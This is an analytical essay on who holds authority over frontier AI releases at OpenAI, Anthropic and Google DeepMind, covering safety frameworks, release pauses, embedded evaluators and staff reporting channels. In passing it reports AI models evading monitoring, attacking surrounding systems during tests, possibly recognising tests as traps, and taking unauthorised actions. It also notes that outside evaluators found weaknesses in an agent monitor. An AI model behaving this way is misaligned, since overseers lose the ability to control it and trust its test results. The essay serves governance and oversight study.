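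Executives, as well as staff, appear to worry about AI risk. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model, and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but softened it for the press (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). If Coxon is right, staff and executives may largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether to stop.

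### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic say their most powerful coding models are building themselves. An engineer who once wrote a program line by line may now describe what it should do and check the result, so it is less obvious that she knows the system best.

The change matters less for what engineers know about the model itself. A model's behaviour comes from its training, and nobody could ever predict it in detail by reading the code. OpenAI's designers sensed that GPT-4o was off by talking to it, which they could have done even if an AI had written all the training software. The greater difficulty is that models are getting harder to understand. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, performs better than earlier models but is also better at avoiding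 monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Sam Altman told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters."

Engineers have more knowledge to lose about the software around the model. This software prepares the data, scores the answers, runs the tests and controls what the model may do. Engineers who write a test have to decide what counts as a failure, and so learn what the test will miss. They may not learn this if they ask an AI for the test and see that the system passes. In the invented case, an AI tool might write both the dosage calculator and its tests assuming that parents always use kilograms. Every test would pass, and the engineer who approved them would know about as much as the ethics reviewers did after reading their two hundred conversations.

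AI tools could also help an engineer see more of the system. She could ask one to find every place where the program handles a child's weight, including modules that other teams wrote, and to try thousands of unusual entries. That might reduce the narrowness that Widder and Nafus described, if she spends the time she saves examining the whole system rather than shipping more features. To measure the effect, a company could ask engineers to predict how a system will respond to odd inputs, then compare their accuracy on parts they wrote with their accuracy on parts an AI wrote.

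Developers don't expect to become unnecessary. *What do software developers think about the automation of their work* (Krzywdzinski, 2026), an international survey, found that as automation increases, the remaining tasks become less standardised but still require problem-solving and collaboration. Engineers will probably still need the kind of judgement that OpenAI's designers showed. But developers who already worked in highly automated settings were considerably more worried about their job security. The engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed found it harder to object when they feared for their income.

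Automation may also weaken engineers' bargaining position. One of those engineers argued in 2022 that developers had a duty to be stubborn about ethics because "This work doesn't get done without us." Companies can now use AI to do much of that work, so a threat to resign is probably less effective than it was, except from the few researchers who would be very hard to replace.

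## Who has the last word on release

Engineers who can no longer hold up a release by refusing to work on it depend on whoever has the formal authority to stop it. The safety frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include rules about this authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules identify who decides, but it is harder to tell at Google DeepMind.

### The rules at three developers

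The *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, April 2025) describes how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company, reviews a new model. Staff test the model and send the results to the group, which judges whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could cause severe harm in an unprecedented way, so OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. The group then reads a second report, on the safeguards, and can recommend release, ask for more testing or recommend stronger protection.

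The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's wording. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The group does decide whether the framework covers a particular model when that is unclear. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, refers readers back to these rules and adds that the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes.

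Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who received the experts' file on Claude Mythos Preview, shares the final decision with the chief executive. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any release or development plans that depend on it. The policy's governance section has no rule for disagreements between them.

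The two of them then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body that appoints directors to Anthropic's board. The board and the trust therefore usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it. However, both must approve the Risk Report if *marginal risk* plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's own models add little danger because competitors' models would create most of it anyway.

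That is a sensible exception, because an executive who wants to release a model can nearly always point to a rival who is about to release a similar one. But someone has to judge whether that argument played a "major role". The officer's duties include "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the officer, who is one of the two people whose decision would need approval, may also determine whether it needs approval.

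OpenAI has a similar clause with different protections. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first conclude that this won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause does not require the board's approval.

Under the framework Google published in April 2026, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability can be released publicly only after an "appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk. The section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", but names no committee or executive. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, calls this section "thin". The function is probably Google DeepMind's Launch Review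 forum, which, according to Google, approves model releases. Google DeepMind's staff may know whom to persuade, but outsiders can't hold anyone responsible for a decision if they don't know who made it.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can review decisions |
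| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody in ordinary cases; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind | Safety, legal and compliance reviewers | An "appropriate governance function", probably the Launch Review forum | Not specified |

The last column lists only powers described in the frameworks. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive even if the safety framework doesn't mention it, but that is a drastic way to settle a dispute over one model.

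### How the frameworks scored

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks of this kind. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

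Governance, which includes the question of who decides, had the widest gap between ordinary and best practice. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that combined its competitors' best practices would have scored 75%. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined would have scored only 39%. Companies could improve their governance a good deal by copying one another, but they may need new science to analyse the risks properly.

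The researchers found it unclear who had the final say or a veto. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, the third of Schuett's three lines. More than half also scored zero on having an executive risk officer, while Anthropic scored 75%.

These scores measure documents, so a careful company would score badly if its framework were short, and a company could score well by publishing promises it ignored. The researchers also compared a young industry with ones that have had decades of practice. Anthropic and Google have both revised their frameworks since, so the ranking may have changed. Even so, documents are a fairer basis for judging decision rights than for judging, say, the quality of a company's testing. If a reviewer's power to stop a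 launch isn't written down, an executive can deny that it exists during a dispute, when the reviewer most needs it.

### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own work after the break-in at Hugging Face, as it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. It immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. The company says the new security requirements came at "great cost" and delayed research.

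At the same time, OpenAI was assessing Astra, a model that had taken no part in the break-in. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It imposed stricter monitoring without waiting for proof. On August 28, it restarted the large training run. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model to the public two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

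OpenAI gave evidence for that judgement. In tests of whether users could trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model faced a very hard task and could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. That result is reassuring unless Astra recognised the test as a trap, and somebody at OpenAI had to judge how likely that was.

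OpenAI's accounts of the pause use "we" throughout, so readers can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, who ordered it or whether the board had a say in restarting the training. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a costly delay. It is much weaker evidence that anyone there can stop a project against the chief executive's wishes, because the chief executive may not have objected. The company had just suffered a serious and very public failure, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the employees' letter asking for a way to slow AI development.

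OpenAI also made its first decision about a Critical model under rules it was already rewriting. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress and that most of the existing text dated from 2023. OpenAI cleared Astra for release two weeks later, and its explanation did not mention a finished revision.

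Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses at both companies but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." Adler has a point, because when executives can begin and end a pause at their discretion, staff have little basis for predicting what will happen next time.

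One of OpenAI's new rules is more predictable. Software now monitors training and testing for signs of unauthorised behaviour. If it detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This lets the staff on duty decide whether to stop an expensive experiment. It also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o had only their unease to set against good test results. OpenAI's framework has no similar default for a disputed launch.

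### Should builders decide?

When engineers, reviewers and executives disagree about a launch, the final decision should ideally go to someone who understands the system, has little to gain from releasing it, is accountable for the result, and can act in time. Nobody in or around an AI company does well on all four.

The argument for builders is simple:

1. The last word should go to whoever can best judge whether a system is dangerous.
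2. The people who built the system can best judge that.
3. Therefore, the builders should have the last word.

The second premise is only partly true. Builders often notice faults first, but they may know less than an ethics reviewer about how a loan model affects poor neighbourhoods, or less than a biologist about which laboratory instructions are dangerous.

Judging the danger is only part of deciding whether to release a model. The company also has to decide how much the possible harm matters, and building the model gives an engineer no special authority on that question.

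Builders also have mixed incentives, since they want people to use what they have made. And when several hundred people have worked on a model, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for releasing it. But an engineer watching a training run can stop it in minutes, well before a committee could meet. Speed and first-hand knowledge are good reasons to let builders halt something temporarily, but not to let them launch something that everyone else wants to hold back.

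### Should internal reviewers decide?

Reviewers see less of the system but can be more detached, depending on who controls their jobs. At OpenAI, a member of the Safety Advisory Group who objects to a launch needs the same leadership to renew their appointment within a year. The company's framework also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is reasonable advice but could discourage members from recommending a long delay.

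Schuett's three lines of defence model specifies who oversees whom, but not who has the final say if reviewers challenge a product team and the team refuses to change its mind.

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, by Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, describes five main design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. A committee with a veto can still be weak if the chief executive picks its members or it can't afford to run its own tests. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to make the Safety Advisory Group's advice binding, which would change one of the five. The chief executive would still choose the group's members and could appoint people who seldom block a release. For a real veto, OpenAI would also have to let its board appoint the members and make them hard to remove.

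If reviewers have a veto, they might block releases too often, and executives might become less careful because they expect the reviewers to catch anything serious.

### Should executives decide?

A release affects customers, staff, investors and the public, and someone has to weigh their interests. The case for letting executives decide is that they can see all these interests and that a board can punish them if they choose badly. The point about the board holds only if the directors hear about a disagreement early enough and care about the people who could be harmed.

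Anthropic's rules do fairly well at keeping directors informed, because the board and the trust receive the internal criticism along with the decision. OpenAI's framework does not require leadership to tell the board that it has overridden the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's committee can ask for reports, but it has to know there is something to ask about.

Timing is a bigger problem, because the power to reverse a decision is most useful before release, when the board may not yet have heard of the dispute. A director who learns of it after launch can insist on withdrawing the model, as OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. But if the model has already helped someone design a weapon, that person will still have the design.

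Outsiders can't easily judge whether directors care enough about safety. Directors normally have duties to the company and its owners, but not to most of the people a dangerous model might hurt. A body such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust could make up for this if it learns of a dispute over a release in time and is willing to confront the executives.

Safety frameworks still leave executives with more to judge than once seemed likely. Under these frameworks, a company adds specified safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that this had worked less well than it had hoped, because the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported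 a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

In those cases Anthropic was cautious and added the safeguards. Another executive could look at the same results and decide to wait for better evidence before adding them. When test results are less conclusive, a release depends more on the temperament of the person deciding, so there is more reason for someone else to check the decision.

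### Should outsiders decide?

Outsiders are usually the most independent, but they know the least. Most outside evaluators have tested models through the same kind of remote connection that software developers use, and have seen little of how a company supervises its models internally.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests placing evaluators inside the company, usually in its offices. They would have access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

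Two AI companies have brought in outside evaluators. In March 2026, one person from METR, an AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

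The first pilot shows that an outsider with good access can find problems that staff have missed, and the second shows how much such an assessment depends on its terms. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions. They would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, report the worst cases to the government if the company's own oversight had failed.

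Since the second pilot, the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. Companies have reason to be nervous about this, because evaluators may come across trade secrets or evidence of wrongdoing, and helping them takes up staff time. The evaluators' independence is also uncertain if the company pays them or can send them home. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports would be a good model. Those reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on companies like it for income, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

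Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators access and a route to the board, which falls well short of giving them the last word. Anthropic's policy goes further in principle. It describes third-party governance, with outside bodies determining which developers' safety arguments are adequate, as probably the best way to put its recommendations for the industry into practice. A government agency would be better suited to that job than a private evaluator because it answers to elected politicians and courts. If a private group could veto a product that would have helped millions of people, it is unclear who those people could complain to.

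Speed is the other difficulty with an outside veto. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, so a 30-day review that began with the announcement would have ended after the launch. An outside body with a veto would have to work faster or make companies wait. Evaluators already working on site could work faster because they would not have to learn how everything fits together first.

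### What a second group adds

None of the four groups is good enough to decide alone, but a company can combine their judgments. This helps more if the groups make different mistakes. Suppose builders notice 60% of hazardous releases and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones, while reviewers notice 50% and wrongly object to 5%. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so whether one group misses a hazard has no effect on whether the other does.

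If either group can stop a release, a hazardous one gets through only when both miss it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so they catch 80% of hazardous releases. A safe release goes ahead only when neither group objects, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the company wrongly stops 14.5% of safe releases. If both groups must object to stop a release, they catch 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of hazardous releases and wrongly stop 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of safe ones.

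For 100 releases, 10 of them hazardous, the averages are:

| Who can stop a release | Hazardous releases stopped, out of 10 | Safe releases stopped, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Builders alone | 6 | 9 |
| Reviewers alone | 5 | 4.5 |
| Either group | 8 | 13 |
| Only both together | 3 | 0.5 |

Letting reviewers, and not only builders, stop releases catches two more hazards but blocks about four more safe products. This is worthwhile if a hazardous release is more than about twice as bad as a needless stop. That is certainly true of the harms that safety frameworks cover, but it may not be true of a chatbot that is occasionally rude. Requiring both groups to agree before a release is stopped is the worst rule for catching hazards, even though it sounds balanced. Managers informally apply much the same rule when they wait for the ethics team to confirm an engineer's worry before acting on it.

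These figures depend heavily on the reviewers being independent of the builders, and real reviewers often learn about a product from the people who built it. Suppose the reviewers rely on the builders' test results and so catch only 10% of the hazards the builders missed, instead of 50%. Together the two groups then catch 60% + (40% × 10%) = 64%. Adding the reviewers stops 0.4 more hazardous releases instead of two. If their false alarms stay the same, they still block about four more safe releases, so a hazardous release would have to be about ten times as bad as a needless stop to justify involving them.

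The company might not notice the difference. The reviewers could still catch half of all hazards, as before, but add almost nothing because the builders had also caught nearly all of those. To find out what reviewers contribute, a company has to count the problems that only they found.

The reviewers of the hypothetical children's medicine assistant had this problem because they read only conversations that the builders had chosen. Choosing their own test cases would have helped more than hiring a third reviewer to read the same two hundred conversations. Builders and reviewers who use the same AI model to look for faults have a similar problem, since both will miss whatever the model misses.

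Shared incentives have a different effect. Suppose the deadline is so important at one launch in four that neither group dares to object. If the groups still catch 80% of hazards at the other launches, they catch 60% overall. Adding another group whose bonuses depend on the same deadline wouldn't help at the launches where nobody objects. A company would do better to add someone who loses nothing if the launch slips, such as an embedded evaluator with a secure contract.

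All the percentages are invented, and no developer has published real ones. A company could estimate them by planting faults in test versions of its products and recording who found each one.

### Separating the power to stop from the power to release

Stops are final in this calculation, so blocking 13 safe products looks like a large loss. In practice, a company could treat an objection as a hold of a few days while someone investigates. Either group could impose a hold, and an executive would decide whether to lift it.

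Of the 21 releases that the two groups stop, eight are hazardous and 13 are safe. If an executive investigates and lifts 80% of the holds on safe releases and 20% of those on hazardous ones, the company stops 6.4 hazardous releases and 2.6 safe ones. It therefore stops more hazardous releases and fewer safe ones than it would if either builders or reviewers decided alone.

If a hurried executive lifts 90% of the holds on safe products and 70% of those on hazardous ones, the company stops only 2.4 hazardous releases, fewer than it would by requiring builders and reviewers to agree. Letting more people place holds doesn't help much if the person who can lift them is careless.

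The executive should keep the last word in ordinary cases, but with conditions. Builders and internal reviewers should each be able to impose a short hold without permission. An executive who wants to lift a hold should have to explain why in writing and send that explanation, along with the original objection, to a board committee. The committee could then use its power to reverse the decision before the system is released. Evaluators working inside the company should be able to read the same papers and take an objection to the committee themselves. When a mistake could kill large numbers of people who never agreed to the risk, a government body with technical staff should have the final say, because even a well-informed board has too much at stake in the company's success.

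Executives may object that holds would be disastrous in an emergency, such as when attackers are already using a security flaw and the company needs to release a fix. Delaying the fix by even one day could do more harm than releasing it. This justifies an exception for urgent fixes, with the explanation given afterwards. It doesn't justify an exception for a new model because a competitor might get to market a week earlier, although executives will sometimes be tempted to call that an emergency too.

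A board committee could read every explanation before the launch, which answers another objection, that directors would have too much paperwork. With the more careful executive, the company would lift about 12 holds for every 100 releases.

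## Formal channels for staff to raise concerns

Only the builders and reviewers working on a release could place a hold on it. An employee on another team who notices a danger, or one whose manager has decided to accept it, needs another way to reach someone with authority. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published procedures for this, and the two companies would handle the same complaint quite differently.

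Suppose an engineer maintains the software that monitors her company's AI agents for dangerous behaviour. The company has told the public that this software checks every session. She discovers that it has skipped a tenth of sessions for the past month. Her manager switched it off for one research team because it slowed their experiments, and says he will switch it back on after the next launch.

### Her complaint at OpenAI

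The policy OpenAI (2026) adopted in January encourages her to start with ordinary discussion, because people need a lot of context to judge a safety concern. Managers must listen and pass problems on promptly. But her manager made the decision she is complaining about, so he has little reason to pass her complaint on.

She can take the concern to the Compliance team at any time without going through him. If she doesn't want to give her name, she can use the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting system OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The Compliance team also runs the Integrity Line, so the same people will read her report either way.

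OpenAI says it can't see the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. Compliance can send her questions through the system, and she can answer anonymously. But the details in her report could still identify her. If only four people have looked at the monitoring logs she describes, anyone who reads the report can guess that one of them wrote it. OpenAI restricts the details to people who need them, but Compliance has to consult experts on the subject, and the obvious expert on the monitoring software may be her manager. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case, but its procedure for safety concerns doesn't mention such a check.

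Compliance and the experts then consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. That could work well here, because a manager who quietly turns off monitoring has probably exceeded his authority, and executives who believe the software checks every session lack an important fact. Compliance would have good reason to take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

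As with the children's medicine assistant, though, Compliance could close the case if the head of research had read a memo about the gap and approved it. The process is good for informing executives who don't know about a problem, but much less useful when an executive knows about it and is willing to take too much risk.

Compliance will tell the engineer when the review is over and share the outcome "to the extent appropriate", but it has no deadline for doing so. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but only under its procedure for misconduct. The board will hear about her concern only if Compliance decides to escalate it. The policy describes no appeal, although she is free to go to a government agency without telling OpenAI first.

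An OpenAI employee who wants monitoring turned back on could get deadlines and a conflict-of-interest check for her complaint by accusing her manager of intentionally breaking a safety policy. It is odd that OpenAI makes firmer promises to employees who want a colleague investigated than to those who only want the monitoring restored.

### Her complaint at Anthropic

At Anthropic, an employee who noticed that monitoring had been missing for a month would first have to work out whether anyone had broken the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must keep its practices in line with the safeguards in its latest Risk Report, or else "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". The gap looks noteworthy, but the company might not have broken the rule yet, because it could still disclose the gap in the next Risk Report, which may be months away.

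In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy, in force internally since February, that lets staff make informal inquiries about possible violations. This is useful when the rules are unclear, and it is probably less frightening than filing a complaint. However, an informal inquiry does not count as a report, and Anthropic's duties to investigate, keep a record and inform the board apply only to reports. An employee may wrongly think they have made a report because someone promised to look into their concern. Anyone who wants to make a report would be wise to say so in writing.

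She can make that report anonymously or under her own name, and she has some choice of recipients, who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes an earlier version with narrower options, under which reports went to the officer and complaints about the officer went to Anthropic's president. Now at least one recipient of a complaint about the officer must be a board member. That is an improvement, but the RSP does not require this director to be independent of management, so a chief executive on the board would qualify.

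Anthropic promises to investigate every report promptly, correct any problem it confirms and document its findings. This promise is stronger than OpenAI's on safety concerns, because somebody has to establish what happened to the monitoring. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, and could decide that the gap isn't noteworthy or that the next Risk Report will cover it, in which case the investigation would find no breach and the monitoring could stay off.

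The officer could not keep the complaint from the directors for long, because the board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the company rejected. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board and may tell the public. The RSP does not guarantee that the engineer will hear the result or be able to appeal. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. This review might reveal that the channel had stopped working, but probably too late to help the engineer.

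Because the channel covers only breaches of the RSP, whether staff can use it depends little on how dangerous a problem is. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, which it judged to pose minimal risk. An employee could have reported the delay as a breach, but probably not the wrong doses in the children's medicine assistant.

The July version of the RSP and the February reporting policy are still current at Anthropic. The company's policy page, which it updated on December 2, 2026, links to both.

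| | OpenAI, safety concern | OpenAI, misconduct | Anthropic, suspected RSP breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Compliance | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or several others | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive |
| What they try to establish | Whether the right people are deciding with sufficient information | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the company broke the RSP |
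| Deadline | None | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update in 30 days | "Promptly" |
| What the board hears | Whatever Compliance escalates | Serious cases may go to the Audit Committee | All reports, in quarterly updates |
| Appeal | None described | None described | None described in the RSP |

### How outside groups rate the channels

OpenAI's (2024) original policy was three pages long and dealt mainly with misconduct. AIWI made 13 recommendations for improving it. In a preliminary assessment of the 2026 version, the group found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. The group welcomed the separate route for safety concerns and the larger role for Compliance, since the Legal team, whose main duty is to protect the company, had previously been heavily involved.

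AIWI also credited OpenAI with the new deadlines. That is too generous, because an employee who reports a safety concern doesn't get them.

AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from lawyers, human resources and executives. OpenAI's policy gives the engineer no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee if she disagrees with the outcome. Only the appendix for the European Union requires her consent before OpenAI reveals her identity beyond authorised staff. OpenAI doesn't explain how it monitors whether the system works. AIWI lists several requirements of California law that the policy does not mention, and warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable.

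The lack of a route to the board is probably the most serious gap. Compliance can make an honest mistake about whether a dispute deserves the directors' attention, and under this policy nobody could correct it.

In the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of seven experts graded nine developers on governance and accountability, using evidence collected up to June 3. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

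Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth is the company's structure and mission. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is compatible with AIWI's view that OpenAI has the most comprehensive policy. The panel may have given Anthropic credit for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has little to do with how the company handles complaints.

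Other companies have disclosed less. In January, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies, although it had noted a month earlier that some companies had published fragments. But Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy was one of the industry's improvements. Both could be right if Google has disclosed a good deal about its policy without publishing the full text.

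Meta was the only one of five American companies that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2025, but it answered in 2026. The institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways. xAI answered the previous survey but is not among the companies that answered the latest one.

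The index does not cover Microsoft, which has a public code of conduct and a reporting line that accepts anonymous complaints. Its safety framework directs employees with concerns about AI to these general channels. Most large companies have similar channels for reporting bribery and harassment. An engineer with a technical concern can't tell from the public description whether the first person to read her report will understand it.

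### The argument for a formal channel

The case for these channels has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People inside an AI company often see a danger before anyone else does.
2. Their managers can stop a warning from reaching someone with the power to act.
3. A written record makes it harder for people in power to ignore a warning or deny that they received it.
4. Companies should therefore give staff a defined route around their managers and keep a record of what they report.

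Insiders are better placed to notice problems before release and in systems that the public never uses. Nobody outside the invented company could have noticed the gap in its monitoring. This advantage shrinks after release, when millions of people can see a model misbehave, as they did with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Staff may also overlook social harms that outsiders notice, which is a reason to let more people use the channel. OpenAI's policy covers contractors as well as employees, and AIWI thinks an earlier version of Anthropic's policy also covered research partners and outside evaluators.

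Employees can report only what the company lets them see. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now must share them with at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic expects those who see the unredacted reports to object if the public version hides too much. A growing company has good reasons to limit who sees its most sensitive information, but this leaves fewer people able to notice a problem and makes it easier to guess who complained.

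Managers can block a warning without being dishonest, because they may be busy or unconvinced. Suppose a concern must pass through three managers to reach an executive, and each passes it on 80% of the time. The chance that the executive hears about it is 0.8³, or about 51%. If the employee also has a separate channel that works 70% of the time, the chance that both routes fail is 0.49 × 0.3, or about 15%.

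Adding the channel raises her chance of being heard from 51% to 85% if the two routes fail independently. But if the people who run the channel also defer to her managers, she may gain almost nothing.

### Whether the company can capture the channel

Compliance staff work for the executives whose decisions they may have to question. Even honest staff may favour those executives, because it can be easier to believe a senior colleague they have known for years than an anonymous message.

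The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's legal department. AIWI quotes the center as saying that company lawyers have no duty to pass complaints on to the government and must act in the company's interest. AIWI suggests that before using a channel, employees should consider how likely senior managers are to be unaware of the problem, and whether the report fits their commercial interests.

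By that standard, the engineer has a good chance if the executives would be shocked to learn that monitoring was off, but a poor one if they asked for faster experiments and preferred not to know how her manager achieved them. In the second case, the channel could leave her worse off, because the executives would learn that someone was unhappy and could prepare a defence before she went to a regulator.

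A company could reduce this danger by automatically sending a copy of every serious safety report to a director with no management job. The director wouldn't need to investigate each one. Compliance staff would know that someone they didn't work for could compare the complaint with their response, so dismissing a valid one would be riskier for them. Anthropic's quarterly updates partly serve this purpose, but a company may train and release a model between updates.

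### Noise

A channel that is easy to use will attract weak complaints. Some will come from people who misunderstood a test, and others from people who lost an argument and want to reopen it. If reviewers spend their time on these, they may miss a serious concern.

Suppose employees file 300 reports a year, six of which describe a serious danger, and the company can investigate only 60 properly. If it picks 60 at random, it will investigate about one of the six serious reports. But suppose an expert first spends an hour on each report, keeping 90% of the serious ones and ruling out 85% of the rest. On average, that leaves 5.4 serious reports and about 44 others, few enough for the company to investigate them all.

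Judging from these invented numbers, noise seems manageable if the person sorting the reports is good at it. Reports also have to be sorted by danger. OpenAI's test is whether the right people are deciding, regardless of how serious the harm would be, so a report about an informed executive's terrible decision could be discarded along with the trivial ones.

Anthropic accepts only reports of suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This screens out many irrelevant complaints, such as those about the company's marketing, but it also excludes reports of new dangers that the policy's drafters didn't foresee.

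### Whether reporting replaces debate

Safety questions often benefit from open argument. An engineer who posts a strange test result in a shared forum may get an explanation within an hour from someone on another team who has seen it before. If she sends it to Compliance instead, a few people will read it in private, and the colleague who could explain it may never see it. Managers could also misuse the formal channel by telling anyone who raises an awkward point in a meeting to file a report.

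OpenAI seems aware of this objection, because its policy sensibly treats ordinary discussion as the normal way to resolve a safety concern and the formal channel as a backup. The objection is a good reason not to make staff use the formal channel first, but it is a weak argument against having one, since open debate favours people who are senior, confident and secure in their jobs. A new employee on a temporary visa may not want to contradict her director in front of 200 colleagues. More debate also doesn't help someone who has already argued her case and found that nobody with authority was listening.

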